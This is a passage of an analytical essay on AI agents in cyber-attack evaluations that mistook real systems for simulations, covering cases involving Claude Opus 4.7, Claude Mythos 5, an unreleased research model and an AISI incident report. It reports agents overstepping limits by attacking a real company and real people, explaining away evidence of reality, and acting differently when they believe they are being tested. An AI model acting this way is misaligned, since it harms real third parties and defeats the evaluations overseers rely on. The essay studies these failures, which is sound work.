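- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it did not stop for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and took automated activity by outsiders for actors in the exercise.
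- An unreleased research model treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

These cases are better evidence of belief than a single sentence would be, because Mythos 5 used its conclusion to interpret what happened next, and the research model acted differently when its conclusion changed. In the two runs where Opus 4.7 explained the company away, it no longer thought its target was simulated but still thought that attacking the target was part of a test, which is another reason to treat simulations and tests separately.

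Anthropic warns that these are three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. It describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because in most cases the models were wrong about where they were. Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation. The interpretation also fits the research model much better than it fits Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising where it really was.

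In the Opus 4.7 case, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. The name in the instructions did not refer to the real company, for the same reason that "Helen Marsh" does not refer to a stranger. But once the model was interacting with the company's systems and getting information from them, its thoughts about "this system" were plausibly about a real system, even though it believed the system was simulated. So when it thought "this system is part of the simulation", its thought was false.

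The same sentence would be true in a properly sealed test, so nobody could tell from a log of narrow content that the model's next action would harm a person.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found a similar problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Taraz and colleagues write that these agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were not. AISI had the agents' written reasoning but, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, could not yet determine whether the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

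Making tests more realistic could make this mistake more common. An agent that weighs the evidence correctly should reason by Bayes' rule:

P(test | history) / P(real | history) = [P(history | test) / P(history | real)] × [P(test) / P(real)].

If the test has exactly the same interface as the real job, the first ratio on the right is always 1, and nothing the agent observes can change how confident it is that it is in a test. Suppose that 99 of every 100 jobs like this one have been tests. The agent should then be 99 per cent confident that it is in a test, even in the one job that is real. In the incidents at Anthropic there were signs that the systems were real, and the models often noticed them. A perfect simulation of the same job would leave no such signs, so an agent that behaved well only when it thought its surroundings were real could not tell when to behave well. Anthropic holds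 that what Mythos 5 did fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its environment.
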